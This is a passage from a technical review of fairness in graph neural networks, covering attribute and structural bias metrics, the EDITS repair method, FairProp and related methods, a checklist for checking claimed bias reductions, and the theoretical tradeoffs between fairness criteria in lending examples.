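Every correlation is positive, and structural bias has the highest one for two of the three models. But with only six data sets, swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking can change a correlation by up to 0.17, so the table cannot show which measure is best.

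The parity difference also depends on the model and how researchers train it. For a GCN on German Credit, Dong and colleagues report 43.1 points, Qian and colleagues 36.7, and Song and Palanisamy 31.4. With GraphSAGE, Song and Palanisamy report 14.0. The same attribute gap among the same clients can therefore lead to parity differences that vary threefold.

### Models with and without edges

To isolate the effect of the edges, Qian and colleagues compared a GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that uses each person's attributes but ignores the edges. The table gives the statistical parity difference in points, with its spread across runs, and the accuracy.

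| Data set | MLP parity difference | GCN parity difference | MLP accuracy | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 7.25 ± 6.35 | 36.67 ± 11.62 | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| Recidivism | 0.76 ± 0.54 | 7.43 ± 0.91 | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| Credit Defaulter | 2.26 ± 4.51 | 11.47 ± 1.56 | 76.9% | 73.6% |
| Pokec-z | 2.76 ± 0.72 | 4.76 ± 1.00 | 65.2% | 69.4% |
| Pokec-n | 6.57 ± 1.14 | 7.84 ± 0.76 | 67.4% | 70.2% |
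| NBA | 4.00 ± 0.92 | 2.03 ± 0.86 | 67.3% | 72.0% |

In the first three data sets, where edges link similar records rather than represent social ties, using the edges raised the parity difference by 7 to 29 points and did not noticeably improve accuracy. A lender with this kind of data could leave out the edges without noticeably reducing accuracy.

On the other three data sets, which contain real social ties, the edges improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points and changed the parity difference by 2 points or less. The drop in parity difference on NBA is weak evidence that edges can make decisions fairer, because changing one prediction in a test group of 30 players shifts the group's positive prediction rate by 3.3 points. The equal opportunity difference on the same data also rose, from 0.78 to 3.32.

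The MLP's advantage on two data sets has a simpler explanation than fairness:

- **Credit Defaulter.** The MLP's spread is twice its average, as it would be if the parity difference were zero in four runs out of five and about 11 points in the fifth. The accuracy fits this explanation too. Predicting "no default" for everyone is right for 77.9% of card holders, and four such runs plus one at 73.0% give the published average and spread. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no parity difference, but it is useless to a lender.
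- **German Credit.** The published accuracy and F1 score (a second performance measure) imply that the MLP approved roughly 92% of clients and the GCN roughly 72%, if 70% of the test clients are good risks, as in the full data. With 92% approved, the parity difference could not exceed about 27 points even if the model rejected only women.

A model that predicted every label correctly would have a parity difference of 7.5 points on German Credit and Recidivism and 5.6 on Credit Defaulter, because the groups' true labels differ by that much. The GCN's parity difference is almost exactly 7.5 points on Recidivism, but about five times that on German Credit.

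The results on Recidivism also contradict the previous section's rough prediction that smoothing would leave the racial groups almost indistinguishable. That prediction was unreliable for edges built from similarity.

Qian and colleagues reported the training stage with the smallest decision gaps among those with nearly the best performance. The selection rule affects the figures; for one fairness method on German Credit, three rules gave parity differences of 2.6, 5.6 and 8.2 points.

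### The same records with different edges

Qian and colleagues also made new versions of the three similarity-based data sets by changing only the edges, so the attribute gap is identical in both versions. In German Credit, for example, they removed 4,000 edges between men with good credit and men with bad credit. They then added 2,500 edges between people who shared both gender and credit label.

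| Data set | GCN parity difference, original edges | GCN parity difference, new edges |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 36.7 ± 11.6 | 24.5 ± 3.5 |
| Recidivism | 7.4 ± 0.9 | 10.0 ± 1.5 |
| Credit Defaulter | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 16.9 ± 1.4 |

The parity difference fell in one data set and rose in two, which no measure of the attributes alone could have predicted. The new edges depend on the true labels, which a lender would not know in advance, so the size of the changes is artificial.

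In one of their synthetic networks, edges create a difference between two groups with equal shares of positive labels. People with negative labels in group 0 have edges to one another twice as often as those in group 1, so smoothing gives a clearer signal in group 0. The GCN wrongly predicted a positive label for about 5% of the people with negative labels in group 0 and 21% of those in group 1. Its parity difference was 11.0 points, compared with 1.8 for the MLP.

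A large parity difference can also come from accurate predictions. In the Sport network, the task is to predict from tweets and Twitter connections whether an athlete plays basketball or baseball. About 92% of the white athletes and 7% of the black athletes play baseball. The GCN predicted the sport correctly for 95% of athletes and had a parity difference of 81 points, but an equal opportunity difference of only 3.5 points.

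### Biased attributes and biased edges

Song and Palanisamy separated the two sources with synthetic data. They gave each person two sensitive attributes, a major and a minor one, and trained a two-layer graph neural network on each combination of biased or debiased node attributes and edges. The last column gives the squared distance correlation between the predictions and both sensitive attributes together.

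| Attributes | Edges | Parity difference, major | Parity difference, minor | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Debiased | 15.4 ± 1.8 | 29.2 ± 1.7 | 0.268 |
| Debiased | Biased | 35.9 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.6 | 0.170 |
| Biased | Biased | 35.8 ± 1.6 | 11.6 ± 0.9 | 0.275 |
| Debiased | Debiased | 10.5 ± 4.2 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 0.126 |

For the major attribute, biased edges produced a parity difference of about 36 points whether or not the attributes were biased. An analyst who checked only the attributes would have considered the network with unbiased attributes safe, because the squared distance correlation between its attributes and the groups was just 0.045.

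For the minor attribute, adding biased edges to biased attributes lowered the parity difference from 29 to 12 points. Two sources of bias can therefore offset each other, and removing one could make decisions less equal.

Song and Palanisamy conclude that most of the bias comes from the attributes and that edges mainly amplify it. The combined measure in the last column supports this, but the parity differences for the major attribute do not. Decisions also remained unequal when both sources were debiased, partly because some bias was left. In the debiased network, 65% of edges still joined people with the same major attribute.

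### Recent tests of whether data predict decisions

The most detailed recent test uses tabular data and medical images, which have no edges. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measures group separability with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

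They then trained models to predict the true labels, first on the original labels and then on deliberately biased ones. In the most extreme version, they changed every positive label in the disadvantaged group's training data to negative. They tested every model on unaltered data.

| Data set (groups compared) | Separability (AUC) | Equal opportunity difference, original labels | Equal opportunity difference, all positives flipped |
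|---|---|---|---|
| Folktables, employment (ethnicity) | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Compas, reoffending (ethnicity) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| German Credit (age) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin images (skin type) | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Adult, income (gender) | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Crime, violent crime rate (ethnicity) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, income (marital status) | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
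| NIH, chest X-rays (gender) | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

With the original labels, the rank correlation between separability and the equal opportunity difference is only 0.17. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's gender almost perfectly, yet the model found disease almost equally often in sick women and sick men. With flipped labels, the correlation is 0.83.

The likely reason is that a model can learn to treat a group worse only if it can recognise the group's members. Separability makes this possible, and biased labels reward it during training. Ceccon and colleagues confirmed the pattern within single data sets. When they removed, one at a time, the attributes most strongly correlated with the group, flipping labels had less effect on the equal opportunity difference.

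Other studies of data without edges report more encouraging results. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (2024) found a linear relationship between fairness metrics computed on the training data and those computed on the model's predictions when the size and distribution of the training data changed. Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Discriminatory Bias in Classification Datasets*, collected many data sets and found that their general characteristics can serve as easily computed indicators of the risk of bias. These indicators can help an organisation decide which data sets to examine first.

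The recent evidence on networks is less direct. Zhu and colleagues built synthetic networks with adjustable amounts of bias in the attributes or the edges. Their gradient-based score, which needs no group labels, rose almost in proportion to the bias they added. This shows that bias in the data affects a model's errors during training, but real networks have no known amount of bias to compare against.

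*DHG-Bench* (2025) tested neural networks for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes. These networks generally had larger decision gaps than an MLP, including on Credit Defaulter, but their fairness rankings varied widely between data sets. The MLP was also the least accurate model, so its smaller gaps may come partly from giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

*Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* found that several properties of the edges, including how unequally information reaches the two groups, affected fairness in predicting which people will connect, even when homophily stayed constant. The attribute gap and homophily are therefore not enough to anticipate decision gaps on a network.

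## Reducing the gap and checking the result

EDITS introduced the two data metrics and is also a repair method. It changes a network's attributes and edges to bring the two groups' distributions closer together, both before and after smoothing. An organisation can then train any graph neural network on the changed data. The method needs people's group labels but not their true labels, and Dong and colleagues tuned its settings using only the two metrics, not any model's decisions.

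### How EDITS changes the data

For each attribute, EDITS lists every person's original value and their values after each round of smoothing, up to $H$ rounds. With $H = 2$ and equal weight on a client's own value and the neighbours' values, the income list of client 3 in the lender's network is 40, 40.4 and 41.0. EDITS tries to reduce the joint Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups' lists. For any attribute, the gap before smoothing cannot exceed this joint distance, and neither can the gap in the sum over hops if no hop weight is above 1. Reducing the joint distance to zero would therefore reduce both metrics to zero.

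Finding the best matching between the groups after every small change to the data would be slow. EDITS instead uses the estimate from the previous section, known as the dual form of the distance, in which small neural networks score people. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Scoring.** Each attribute has its own network, which learns to widen the difference between the groups' average scores. EDITS keeps the network's weights between $-c$ and $c$.
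2. **Attribute weights.** EDITS multiplies each attribute $m$ by a weight $\theta_m$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights to make that difference smaller.
3. **Edges.** EDITS treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts the entries for the same purpose.

Penalties limit the changes. For the attributes, the second step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_1 + \mu_1 \lVert \tilde{X} - X \rVert^2 + \mu_2 \sum_m \theta_m$$

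where $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the sum of the score differences over all attributes, and $\tilde{X}$ is the changed attribute matrix. A large $\mu_1$ keeps the attributes close to the originals. The edges have two similar penalties, with settings $\mu_3$ and $\mu_4$.

After the last round, EDITS masks (removes) the $z$ attributes with the smallest weights by setting those weights to zero. It then turns the edge entries back into zeros and ones. It removes an edge if its entry fell by more than a set fraction $r$ of the largest fall, and adds new edges by the same rule. If the largest fall is 0.4 and $r$ is 0.5, EDITS removes every edge whose entry fell by more than 0.2. Because the threshold depends on the largest change, some edges will flip even if training barely changed any entry.

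The scoring network has only one layer. If that layer computes just a weighted sum, it can detect only differences in means. It would find no gap in the earlier example where both groups average 50 thousand euros but one includes the poorest and the richest person.

### The published results

The table shows the change in both metrics and the results of a GCN trained on the original data and on the repaired data. The AUC here measures how well the model ranks people by their true label, not by their group.

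| Data set | Attribute gap | Structural bias | Parity difference (points) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | −23% | −10% | 5.7 → 2.7 | 67.8 → 67.4 |
| Pokec-n | −22% | −14% | 3.4 → 0.9 | 63.2 → 61.8 |
| UCSD34 | −9% | −7% | 1.3 → 0.3 | 63.3 → 62.4 |
| German Credit | −62% | −66% | 43.1 → 2.0 | 74.5 → 71.0 |
| Credit Defaulter | −77% | −47% | 12.9 → 9.1 | 73.6 → 70.2 |
| Recidivism | −59% | −53% | 7.9 → 5.4 | 86.9 → 86.0 |

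Dong and colleagues also trained GraphSAGE and GIN models, and the parity difference fell in all 18 combinations of model and data set. The AUC fell in 13 of them, by at most 3.5 points, and rose slightly in the other five.

Data sets with larger falls in the attribute gap or structural bias did not tend to have larger falls in the parity difference. Credit Defaulter had the largest relative fall in the attribute gap but the smallest in the parity difference (29%). UCSD34 had the smallest fall in the attribute gap and the second largest in the parity difference (79%). Across the six data sets, the rank correlation with the fall in the parity difference is −0.43 for the fall in the attribute gap and −0.03 for the fall in structural bias.

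The German Credit result needs a further check because the repaired GCN may approve nearly all clients at the cut-off. Its F1 score was 82.4%. If 70% of the test clients are good risks, a model that approves everyone has the same F1 score and a parity difference of zero. The repaired GCN's AUC shows that it still ranks clients by risk, but the published figures do not include the approval rates needed to tell how many it approves.

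On all four data sets tested (German Credit, Credit Defaulter and two synthetic ones), changing only the edges lowered the parity difference more than changing only the attributes.

### A smaller distance with the same information

Multiplying an attribute by 0.4 cuts its Wasserstein-1 distance by 60% but removes no information. The next table shows this for incomes of 20, 30, 40 and 50 in group A and 30, 40, 50 and 80 in group B, which are min-max normalised first.

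| Measure | Original | Multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Standardised gap | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| People whose group the best cut-off identifies | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

As with the mistyped income earlier, a larger weight restores everyone's original score. The smoothed gap also falls by 60%, because smoothing only takes weighted sums of the values. A repair that shrank every column this way would appear to reduce both metrics without changing any edges.

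Shrinking an attribute can still affect a model whose training penalises large weights. If the penalty uses the squares of the weights, the 2.5 times larger weight needed here incurs a penalty 6.25 times as large, so the model may rely on the attribute less. The size of this reduction depends on the training, so the fall in the distance does not measure it.

EDITS multiplies attributes by weights between 0 and 1, so part of its reported reduction could be of this kind. That depends on whether the attributes are normalised again before the second measurement. The paper defines both metrics on normalised attributes but does not say what happens after the repair, and the usage notes for the code do not say either. There are two possibilities:

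- With renormalisation, the weights cancel out. The whole fall in the attribute gap then comes from masking.
- Without it, the fall combines masking, which removes information, with shrinking, which does not.

The analyst can check whether the metric code normalises the data by multiplying every column of the original data by 0.4 and measuring again. If the result is the same, the code normalises.

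### Removing columns changes the average

The sample logs that Dong and colleagues published with their code give both the total gap and the average gap. Dividing the total by the average gives the number of columns averaged, which is smaller after the repair.

| Data set | Columns in the average | Change in total gap | Change in average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27 → 23 | −68% | −62% |
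| Credit Defaulter | 13 → 9 | −35% | −6% |
| Recidivism | 18 → 14 | −63% | −52% |

On Credit Defaulter, the four masked columns had gaps close to the average, so removing them hardly changed the average. The average gap fell by 6% with those columns excluded, but would have fallen by 35% if they had been counted as zeros.

The log for Credit Defaulter also differs from the paper, where the average gap fell by 77%. The settings were probably different. Yet the parity difference fell by similar amounts, from 13.3 to 10.1 points in the log and from 12.9 to 9.1 in the paper. For this data set, the size of the reduction in the attribute gap is a poor guide to the effect on decisions.

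### Other researchers' results with EDITS

Lin and colleagues ran EDITS with its default settings as a comparison for their own method. The parity difference was higher with EDITS than with no repair.

| Data set | Without repair | With EDITS |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 8.86 | 10.36 |
| NBA | 4.00 | 18.15 |

Tuning is probably part of the explanation. The EDITS code uses Recidivism as its default data set, and the number of masked columns that suits Recidivism's 18 attributes may not suit the 59 in Pokec-z. NBA was not among the six data sets in the EDITS paper, so there were no published settings to copy.

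When Dong and colleagues lowered $\mu_1$ from 100 to 0.1 on German Credit, the average attribute gap fell from 0.0063 to 0.0024 and the parity difference fell from 35.3 to 4.6 points. Lowering $\mu_1$ further barely changed the gap, but the parity difference fell to 2.9 points and the F1 score fell from 80.0% to 76.2%. They conclude that any $\mu_1$ or $\mu_3$ between 0.001 and 0.1 works about equally well, but they show this only for German Credit.

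Tuning is not a full excuse for the result, because EDITS is meant to work without reference to any model, so an organisation would have only the two metrics to guide its choice of settings. If the metrics improved on NBA while the parity difference more than quadrupled, they were a poor guide. A rerun would need to report both the metrics and the decisions to show whether this happened. The NBA test set is also so small that a rise of 14 points corresponds to only about four players.

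Kariotakis and Konar used published settings where they existed and got better results on a different task, predicting links in three citation networks. They measured the difference in average predicted probability between pairs of nodes from the same group and pairs from different groups. EDITS reduced this difference from 0.031, 0.014 and 0.081 in their uncorrected model to 0.009, 0.008 and 0.028, with almost the same AUC. When they adapted EDITS to predict a number for each user in Pokec-n, it reduced the difference between the groups' average predictions from 0.152 to 0.020 but increased the average error from 0.199 to 0.586.

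### Hiding the attributes most related to the group

A simpler repair is to delete the columns most strongly correlated with the sensitive attribute. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing changes these correlations in German Credit, and tested whether to rank the columns by their correlations before or after smoothing. They hid the top four columns under each ranking and trained three models. The table gives the parity difference in points.

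| Model on German Credit | Nothing hidden | Ranked before smoothing | Ranked after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 35.17 | 11.39 | 8.29 |
| GIN | 13.56 | 3.01 | 1.46 |
| MLP (no edges) | 29.26 | 8.25 | 6.58 |

Hiding four columns removed most of the difference under either ranking. The GCN's AUC fell only from 74.1% to 73.8% with the first ranking and to 72.8% with the second. But the original attributes included gender, which was among the four columns hidden under the first ranking because it is perfectly correlated with the group. Part of the improvement comes from withholding each client's gender from the model, which many lenders would do anyway.

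The second ranking did better for all three models, which Wang and colleagues attribute to smoothing. But the MLP does not smooth and still improved by 1.7 points, which suggests that smoothing is not the whole explanation. The results table gives no spread across runs, and parity differences on German Credit vary a lot, so a difference of three points may be partly due to chance.

On Credit Defaulter, masking only reduced the GCN's parity difference from 12.86 to 12.00 under both rankings, so the remaining columns and edges still led to nearly the same decisions.

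### Changing the smoothing step

Instead of repairing the data, a developer can change how the model averages over neighbours.

**Balanced sampling.** BeMap samples each person's neighbours so that both groups are about equally represented. If everyone averages over equal numbers from each group, and the sampled neighbours are typical of their groups, the two groups have the same mean after smoothing. Lin and colleagues, who proposed the method, report smaller gaps in decisions between the groups, with competitive accuracy.

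Balancing is possible only for people who have neighbours in both groups. In the lender's network, only clients 3 and 4 do. In the full Pokec-z graph, the average user has 18 friends, about one of whom lives in the other region.

**Dropping edges within groups.** Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, target edges within a group that touch a well-connected person or belong to a triangle. At every smoothing step, the model drops each of these edges with a probability of 10% to 30% and otherwise multiplies its weight by 0.7 to 0.9. People count as well connected if their degree is in roughly the top half, so the rule covers most edges within groups. In the lender's network, it covers all five edges within groups.

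The targeted edges keep between 49% and 81% of their weight on average. In a network where 95% of edges are within groups, even the strongest setting leaves about 90% of the total weight on those edges, so the filter alone should change the smoothed gap only a little. The method also penalises differences between the groups' average predicted probabilities during training, which may account for much of the improvement that Lu and colleagues report.

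**A fairness penalty.** Smoothing can be described as a compromise between making neighbours' values similar and keeping each node's value close to where it started. FMP, from Jiang and colleagues, adds a third aim of keeping the groups' average predicted probabilities close together. They report that it balances accuracy and fairness better than earlier methods on Pokec-z, Pokec-n and NBA.

The penalty did not reduce the gap in every later test. When Kariotakis and Konar ran FMP on Recidivism, the parity difference was 19.1 points, compared with 18.4 for their uncorrected model. They argue that FMP is very sensitive to its settings and that its calculation may not find the best solution.

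**Equal group means.** FairProp, Kariotakis and Konar's own method, shifts everyone's values after each smoothing step so that both groups have the same mean. A person's new value is

$$h_v^* = h_v + \bar{h} - \bar{h}_{g}$$

where $h_v$ is the value after smoothing, $\bar{h}$ is the mean over everyone and $\bar{h}_g$ is the mean of the person's group. Applied once to the eight unsmoothed incomes above, the formula adds 7.5 to everyone in group A and subtracts 7.5 from everyone in group B. The difference in means falls from 15 to 0 and the Wasserstein-1 distance from 15 to 7.5. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic stays at 0.25, so a cut-off can still treat the groups differently.

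FairProp works on embeddings rather than recorded attributes. The next table compares its averages over 20 runs with those of APPNP, the same model without the shift. APPNP processes each person's attributes, then smooths the result several times.

| Data set | Parity difference, APPNP | Parity difference, FairProp | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Defaulter | 3.5 | 0.4 | 80.9% | 80.8% |
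| Recidivism | 18.4 | 3.5 | 67.1% | 66.8% |
| Pokec-z | 5.2 | 0.7 | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Pokec-n | 6.6 | 0.2 | 67.7% | 67.3% |

The parity difference fell by at least 80% on every data set, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. However, the Recidivism result starts from a weak model. Qian and colleagues' GCN and MLP were both at least 17 points more accurate on that data set.

Shifting the values only once, at the end, would also make the means equal. But if one group has 90% of the people, the overall mean is close to that group's mean, so the minority's values move nine times as far as the majority's. Kariotakis and Konar show that a single shift can place almost all the accuracy loss on the minority. Shifting at every step lets the smoothing spread the correction through the network.

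The shift requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and a lender may not be allowed to use gender this way. EDITS needs group labels only while it repairs the data, and Lu and colleagues' method needs them only during training.

### Checklist for a claimed reduction

1. Check that the "before" and "after" figures use the same scaling. Multiply the original data by 0.4 and run the metric to see whether it falls.
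2. Compare the total gap as well as the average, and count the columns in each. Find out whether the sensitive attribute was one of them.
3. Recompute a measure that does not depend on scale, such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for each column. Then train new classifiers to guess the group from the repaired attributes, before and after smoothing.
4. Count the edges that the repair added and removed. For a lender whose edges are payments between clients, an added edge is a payment that never took place.
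5. Train at least two kinds of model on the original and the repaired data, several times each. The fall in the parity difference should be larger than the spread between runs.
6. Look at the approval rate in each group, not only the difference between them, in case the model approves nearly everyone.
7. Ask how the settings were chosen. If the researchers picked the settings with the smallest parity difference on the test data, the result will look better than it would on new people.

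## When a gap is not bias, and when bias leaves no gap

Dong and colleagues count any difference between two groups' distributions as attribute bias. This definition is simple to apply, but it includes differences that are not faults in the data and misses faults that make the groups look alike.

### The case for the definition

The attribute gap needs neither true labels nor a model, so a lender that replaces its model every year can keep using the same measure.

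The definition also fits statistical parity. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves that the difference in approval rates is limited by how well the best possible classifier can guess people's group from their complete records. An organisation can therefore limit unequal approval rates by making group hard to guess from the data it shares, without knowing who will use the data or for what. A small average gap or a small Wasserstein distance gives no such guarantee.

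Whether a difference between groups is suspicious in itself depends on whether there is reason to expect one, and that depends on what the data measure.

### Two assumptions about how data relate to people

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision should depend on, from the observed space, which contains the data that stand in for them. For example, a college may want to admit students with grit, but it can only see their answers to a survey about it. A lender wants to know whether a client can repay, but it sees income and late payments.

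Nobody can observe the construct space, so every claim about fairness rests on an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two:

- **What you see is what you get.** The data reflect the true qualities almost exactly, so people who look different on paper really are different.
- **We're all equal.** The groups have almost the same distribution of true qualities, so a difference on paper comes from somewhere else.

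The second assumption uses the same distance that this field uses to measure bias. It requires the Wasserstein distance between any two groups to be close to zero in their true qualities, not their recorded ones. An attribute gap therefore measures error in the data only if the groups' true qualities are equal. For example, if two groups have the same true incomes but their recorded incomes are 15 thousand euros apart, then the average errors in the two groups' records add up to at least 15 thousand euros.

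"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups may differ, but the decision-maker chooses to treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances people did not choose, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same, but evidence about the groups cannot refute this version because it is a value judgment.

Whether to treat a gap as bias also depends on which point in time matters. A college that wants students who are well prepared today might accept exam results as they are. A college that wants to reward talent at birth has more reason to assume that the groups are equal, since the results also reflect 18 years of unequal schooling.

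Friedler and colleagues show that each assumption calls for a different kind of rule. If the data are accurate, treating similar records similarly is fair, and forcing equal results on the groups is unfair. If the groups are equal and the data are distorted, requiring equal results avoids discrimination, while treating similar records similarly preserves the distortion. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other whenever the data show a difference between groups, so an analyst who finds a gap has to choose between them.

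Dong and colleagues use the term "structural bias" for a gap that appears when values spread along the edges. Friedler and colleagues use it to mean that measurement distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. As an example, they cite research that found that verbal questions in the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American students. No one can calculate this second kind of structural bias from the records alone.

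### Three causes of the same gap

In the first income example, members of group A earn 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand euros, and members of group B earn 30, 40, 50 and 80 thousand. At least three explanations fit these records.

| Explanation | True incomes in group A | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant difference: people in B are older and have more work experience | 20, 30, 40, 50 | Use the incomes as they are |
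| Past injustice: employers kept people in A out of better-paid jobs | 20, 30, 40, 50 | Decide whether its lending should make up for this |
| Faulty measurement: the lender counts only salaries, and people in A also earn money in other ways | 30, 40, 50, 80 | Record all income |

The Wasserstein-1 distance is 15 thousand euros in every row. FairProp shifts both groups to the same mean, which would be wrong even in the third row, where B's incomes were correct and A's were too low by 15 thousand euros on average.

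US law on indirect discrimination also looks at the reason for a difference. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which excluded most of its black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job, so the rule was illegal whatever the company had intended. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the same difference would have been legal.

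### Bias that leaves no gap

Suppose examiners take ten points off the test scores of everyone in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Recorded score | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 50, 60, 70, 80 |

The recorded scores are identical, so every measure of the attribute gap is zero. An employer that hires everyone with a recorded score of 70 or more takes two people from each group, so the statistical parity difference is also zero. But the employer rejects the person in A who deserved 70 and hires the person in B who deserved 70.

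The employer could discover this only with other evidence. For example, it might notice that employees from group A do better work than colleagues from group B who had the same recorded score.

**Biased labels.** An attribute gap is calculated without the true labels, so it also misses errors in them. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, but police arrest members of one group more often for the same crime. A model trained on arrests will then probably treat that group as more dangerous.

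Suppose a lender has 100 clients in each of two groups, A and B, and 60 in each would repay. The two groups have identical attributes, but the lender's files wrongly list 20 of the 60 reliable clients in A as defaulters. A model that uses only the attributes must still approve both groups at the same rate. If the clients are connected in a network, however, the edges may reveal their group, and the model can then learn to approve 40 clients in A and 60 in B, matching the files.

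This model makes no mistakes and has an equal opportunity difference of zero when measured against the files, but it actually approves 67% of the reliable clients in A and 100% of those in B.

Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution to faulty labels, because they are usually the only labels available. They note that some practitioners predict arrests for violent crimes instead of minor ones, because the police are thought to record violent crimes more evenly.

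### Gaps that vanish or reverse within occupations

Suppose two lenders record whether each client missed a payment last year. Each has 100 clients in group A and 100 in group B. Most people in A are self-employed, and most people in B have a salary.

| Missed a payment | Group A, both lenders | Group B, first lender | Group B, second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 40 of 80 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
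| Salaried | 5 of 20 (25%) | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All clients | 45% | 45% | 36% |

At the first lender, the gap is zero, but within each occupation people in B miss payments more often. At the second lender, people in A miss payments more often overall, by 9 percentage points, but they miss them less often than people in B who do the same kind of work. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It happens here because self-employed people miss more payments and group A has more self-employed people.

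Whether to compare the groups overall or within each occupation depends on why people are self-employed. If they choose self-employment freely and it makes payments irregular, comparing people within each occupation shows more about how reliable the groups are. If people in A are self-employed because employers refuse to hire them, the overall figure includes the effect of that refusal, and comparing within occupations leaves it out. The records do not show why people in A are self-employed.

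Smoothing can reveal a difference that the overall comparison missed. Suppose each of the first lender's clients has many neighbours, who all share the client's occupation but can belong to either group. Each client's smoothed value is then close to the average for the occupation, which is 55% for self-employed clients and 35% for salaried ones. These smoothed values average 51% in group A and 39% in group B, so smoothing turns a gap of zero into a gap of 12 points. It also makes group A look less reliable, although its members miss fewer payments than members of group B in the same occupation.

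### The cost of removing all difference

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Suppose 30 of 100 clients in A and 50 of 100 in B would repay a loan. If the lender approves 40 people in each group, at least 10 of its decisions in A are wrong, because only 30 would repay. At least 10 are also wrong in B, because the lender turns away at least 10 who would repay.

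Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that in general, if the approval rates are equal, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 20 points here. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 10% or more. The table shows the fewest errors possible if the lender knew exactly who would repay.

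| Clients approved in each group | Errors in A | Errors in B | Reliable clients approved in A | Reliable clients approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in A, 50 in B | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 in both | 0 | 20 | 100% | 60% |
| 40 in both | 10 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 50 in both | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The number of loans determines which group the errors affect. With 30 loans per group, some reliable people in B don't get loans. With 50, the lender gives loans to 20 people in A who cannot repay them, which may hurt them as well as the lender.

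Overall accuracy can hide this. If A has 900 clients and B has 100, and the lender approves 30% of each group, it could be right about everyone in A and wrong about 20 people in B, with an overall error rate of only 2%.

Zhao and Gordon also cover the case where the groups' approval rates are only nearly equal. The two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the difference in approval rates. With a 5-point difference in approval rates, the minimum in the example falls from 20 points to 15. The same rule holds with the total variation distance between the groups' records in place of the difference in approval rates. If a repair gives both groups the same distribution of complete records, the error rates of any model that uses only those records therefore add up to at least 20 points.

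In practice, the loss of accuracy can be small at first. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on 1994 census data to predict which US adults earned at least 50,000 dollars a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They then added a penalty that made it harder to guess people's gender from the network's internal values.

| Strength of the penalty | Statistical parity difference (points) | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates |
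|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 16.2% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.6% | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 20.1% | 36.0% |

The parity difference fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points while the overall error rose by less than one point. The network's error was already above the theoretical minimum, so reducing the parity difference did not require many more errors. Increasing the penalty further reduced accuracy by 3.5 points and the parity difference by only 0.4.

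The theorem also counts errors against the recorded labels. If the true base rate were 50% in both groups but the lender's files wrongly showed 30% for A, a lender that approved exactly the right people would appear to have a 20% error rate in A.

### Why equal opportunity can conflict with a zero gap

In the first row of the table of 30, 40 or 50 approvals per group, the lender approves everyone who would repay, so the equal opportunity difference is zero, but the statistical parity difference is 20 points. Approving 40 loans in each group removes the statistical parity difference but creates an equal opportunity difference of 20 points.

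Both can be zero at once, as in the last row, but only if the lender can afford enough loans. With 40 loans per group, it would have to turn away 6 of the 30 reliable clients in A and lend to 16 unreliable ones. It would then approve 80% of the reliable clients in each group, but the error rates would add up to 32 points instead of 20.

A stricter standard, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among clients who would not repay. If a lender approves a share $t$ of the clients who would repay and a share $f$ of those who would not, in both groups, the approval rates are $0.3t + 0.7f$ in A and $0.5t + 0.5f$ in B. These are equal only if $t = f$, meaning clients who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than those who would not.

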